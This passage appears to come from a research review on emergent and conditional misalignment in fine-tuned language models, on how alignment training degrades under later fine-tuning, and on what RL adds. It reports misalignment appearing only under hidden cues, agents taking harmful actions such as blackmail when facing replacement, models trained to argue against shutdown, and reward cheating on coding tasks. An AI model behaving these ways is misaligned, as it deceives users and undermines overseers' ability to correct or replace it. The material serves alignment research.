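Those tests used ordinary questions, however. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned models on a mix of insecure code and helpful chat answers. On the usual questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of its training examples were insecure code. The researchers then asked the same questions with a system prompt that told the model to put its answer in a Python template. With only 20% insecure code in the training data, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of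 GPT-4.1's were misaligned. Some misalignment appeared even with 5% insecure code.

The cue does not have to be technical. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes that contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The resulting model gave harmless suggestions to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. A reviewer who tested this model with general questions would have found nothing wrong. The researchers also retested the models trained on insecure code written for a legitimate purpose. When they added a similar explanation to the test questions, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, though GPT-4o was barely affected.

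Adding good examples afterwards seems to work better than mixing them in. Wang and colleagues made a misaligned GPT-4o behave normally again with about 120 examples of secure code, and correct health advice worked almost as well. After training on 10,000 ordinary chat examples, Dubiński and colleagues still found some misalignment, but in only 0.41% of answers with the Python template. Very quick recoveries may be partly an illusion. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to fix a model at once, but that differences in answer length largely explained this. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly make models misaligned and then well behaved again.

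### How far these results apply

The size of the effect varies a great deal between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out questions on the subject of the training data. If a model shows a behaviour at a rate $r$ before training and $r'$ afterwards, its score is

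$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

A rise from 50% to 70% is 40% of the possible increase, so it scores 0.4. The average score was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B but only 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to model size. Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. The fine-tuning method left much of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture unchanged, which may explain its low score.

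Domingues and colleagues also asked their models the eight questions from the original study. After training on insecure code, the eight models had an average misalignment rate of zero on those questions, although discriminatory answers had become more common (a score of 0.18). Earlier reports that a model was unaffected may therefore reflect the choice of questions.

Most of this evidence comes from datasets with a single theme, while a real alignment dataset covers many subjects. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* found that after narrow training, a model's internal activity on the first few words of random web text was enough to reveal what the training had been about. Mixing in pretraining text mostly removed these traces, so models trained on one theme may be poor stand-ins for ordinary assistants. But broad or harmless data can also have side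 effects. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o became slightly incoherent and misaligned after only five to ten training steps on harmless datasets written by people.

### Losing ability by copying another writer

Training on harmless answers can also damage a model's abilities if the answers are unlike what the model would have written. De la Fuente and Conmy found this in a model from the midtraining study by Li, Wichers and colleagues, which had taught Qwen3-32B to accept being replaced. Claude had written the training answers, so they were off-model. Nobody had published results on whether the training affected the model's other abilities. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the original Qwen scored 70%, and the version with alignment SFT but no midtraining scored 46%.

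The researchers repeated the SFT with 9,963 of Claude's answers and tried several ways to avoid the loss. The most successful was to add 2,956 ordinary instructions unrelated to the intended behaviour, with answers written by Qwen itself. The table shows the science scores and the average rate of harmful actions in the midtraining study's two tests of an email agent facing replacement.

| Training examples | Science questions correct | Harmful actions |
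|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40% to 46% |
| Claude's answers | 48% | about 2% |
| Qwen's own answers to the alignment prompts | 61% | 12% |
| Claude's answers mixed with Qwen's ordinary answers | 69% | 4% |
| Claude's answers first, Qwen's ordinary answers afterwards | 71% | 41% |

Mixing in Qwen's ordinary answers from the start preserved nearly all of the model's ability and most of the improvement in behaviour. Adding them afterwards also restored the science score, but harmful actions returned to about their original level. The last row comes from a separate series of runs, so its figures are not strictly comparable with the rest, but the difference in behaviour is too large to be explained by that alone.

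It also mattered that Qwen had written the ordinary answers. In the same test, the science score was 72% with Qwen's answers but only 39% with Claude Sonnet's answers to the same 2,956 instructions, so the benefit did not come from extra variety. The researchers think Qwen's answers keep part of the training close to the model's usual way of reasoning.

Part of the loss came from answers the model never finished. In a run that adjusted all of Qwen's parameters, the model trained on Claude's answers gave a final answer to only 71% of the science questions, compared with 98% for the original. More space to reason would not have helped, because the model answered quickly whenever it answered. It was also less accurate than the original Qwen on the questions it completed, so it had lost some ability. Mixing Qwen's answers into the training data raised the share of completed questions to 96%.

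Training examples that better preserve a model's abilities can teach the intended behaviour less strongly. The researchers found this when they trained small models to express concern for animals or to argue against being shut down. GPT-4.1 wrote the first version of every answer, then either GPT-4.1 or the model being trained, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, rewrote it to bring out the reasons. GPT-4.1's rewrites taught both traits more strongly than Qwen's own. But rewrites by GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5 reduced the science score from about 73% to between 57% and 60%, while Qwen's own rewrites left it at 67% to 69%.

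Rewrites by a larger Qwen model preserved the science score about as well as the student's own, which suggests that answers in a familiar style do little harm even if another model writes them. However, they taught the animal welfare trait less strongly than GPT-4.1's rewrites did. The capability loss may also be limited to certain tasks, since a test of general knowledge in the animal welfare experiment showed no clear difference between the two kinds of rewrite.

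People's answers are also off-model, whichever model learns from them, so human-written demonstrations may have the same cost.

### When later training erases the behaviour

A developer may fine-tune a well-behaved assistant again to teach it a new skill, and customers can do the same with an open model. De la Fuente and Conmy tested whether the good behaviour survives this, using two versions of Qwen3-32B from the midtraining study. One had only been through SFT on Claude's answers, and the other had been trained before SFT on documents explaining the reasons for the intended behaviour. They then trained both versions further on ordinary instructions with Qwen's own answers, none of which encouraged misconduct.

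The researchers measured how much of the improvement each model lost:

$$\text{share lost} = \frac{\text{misconduct after later training} - \text{misconduct before it}}{\text{misconduct of the original Qwen} - \text{misconduct before it}}$$

At its worst point, the model trained only with SFT had lost 88% of its improvement, while the model also trained on the documents had lost 39%. For example, if alignment training had reduced misconduct from 40% to 10%, losing 88% of that gain would bring it back to about 36%, and losing 39% would bring it to about 22%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

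Both models' science scores recovered as their behaviour got worse, so a developer who tested only ability would have seen an improvement and might have released the model. How much of the behaviour is lost may also depend on which parameters the later training adjusts. Alignment SFT often adjusts only a small set of added parameters. In a further test, continuing to adjust those same parameters erased more of the behaviour than adding new ones or adjusting the whole model.

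### What reinforcement learning preserves and adds

For most assistants, the next stage after SFT is RL, which these experiments did not include. Anthropic tested it in *Teaching Claude why* with four versions of a small Claude model:

1. The baseline had SFT on general chat and agentic examples, mostly mathematics, coding and other harmless tasks.
2. Another version first trained on documents about Claude's constitution and then had the same SFT.
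3. A third trained on the documents and then on high-quality examples of avoiding harm.
4. The last trained on the documents and then on high-quality answers to questions about Claude's values.

All four then went through RL on tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour. The researchers tracked misconduct in the honeypot tests, knowledge of the constitution, and results on a lighter version of the automated alignment assessment. The advantage from the documents and the high-quality examples lasted throughout RL, and RL improved the models further.

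This was a favourable test, because the RL rewarded much the same conduct as the examples showed. RL on coding tasks might instead reward a program that passes its tests by cheating. Anthropic does not claim that its documents and examples would stop a model from learning to cheat if the rewards encouraged it. Whether the effects last may also depend on the developer's methods, since OpenAI found that the effects of similar documents tended to disappear after training on reasoning.

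Google DeepMind compared Gemini models at the end of the whole process. In another June 2026 update, its researchers took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, gave them only Gemini's usual SFT, and set them against the production models that the company had released. The tests covered several kinds of behaviour:

- In written dilemmas, an automatic rater judged whether the model made the wrong choice and whether it realised that it was in a test.
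- In safety tests, the researchers measured unsafe answers and over-refusal.
- In a programming task, the model had to speed up an algorithm and could cheat instead of improving it.
- On 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users, automatic raters looked for various unwanted behaviours, though many of their detections were probably false alarms.

The SFT-only models behaved very much like the production models across these tests. The researchers had not expected this, and concluded that pretraining and SFT together cause most of Gemini's safety-related behaviour. They limited the claim to Gemini and said it may not hold for future versions.

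Both companies' results suggest that SFT is an important stage at which to intervene, but they differ on what RL adds. In Anthropic's experiment, RL made the models noticeably safer, while Gemini's later training seems to have changed its safety behaviour very little in either direction. Differences in the RL may explain this. Anthropic chose tasks that targeted harmlessness and used models with room to improve. DeepMind compared finished models and did not describe what their RL had rewarded, so its result does not rule out that RL aimed at safety would have affected Gemini.

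RL could also have influenced the SFT-only Gemini models indirectly. Date confusion and blackmail passed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3 Flash through written answers alone. If the models that wrote Gemini's SFT data had been trained with RL, their answers could pass on some of its effects, and in the comparison these would look like effects of SFT.
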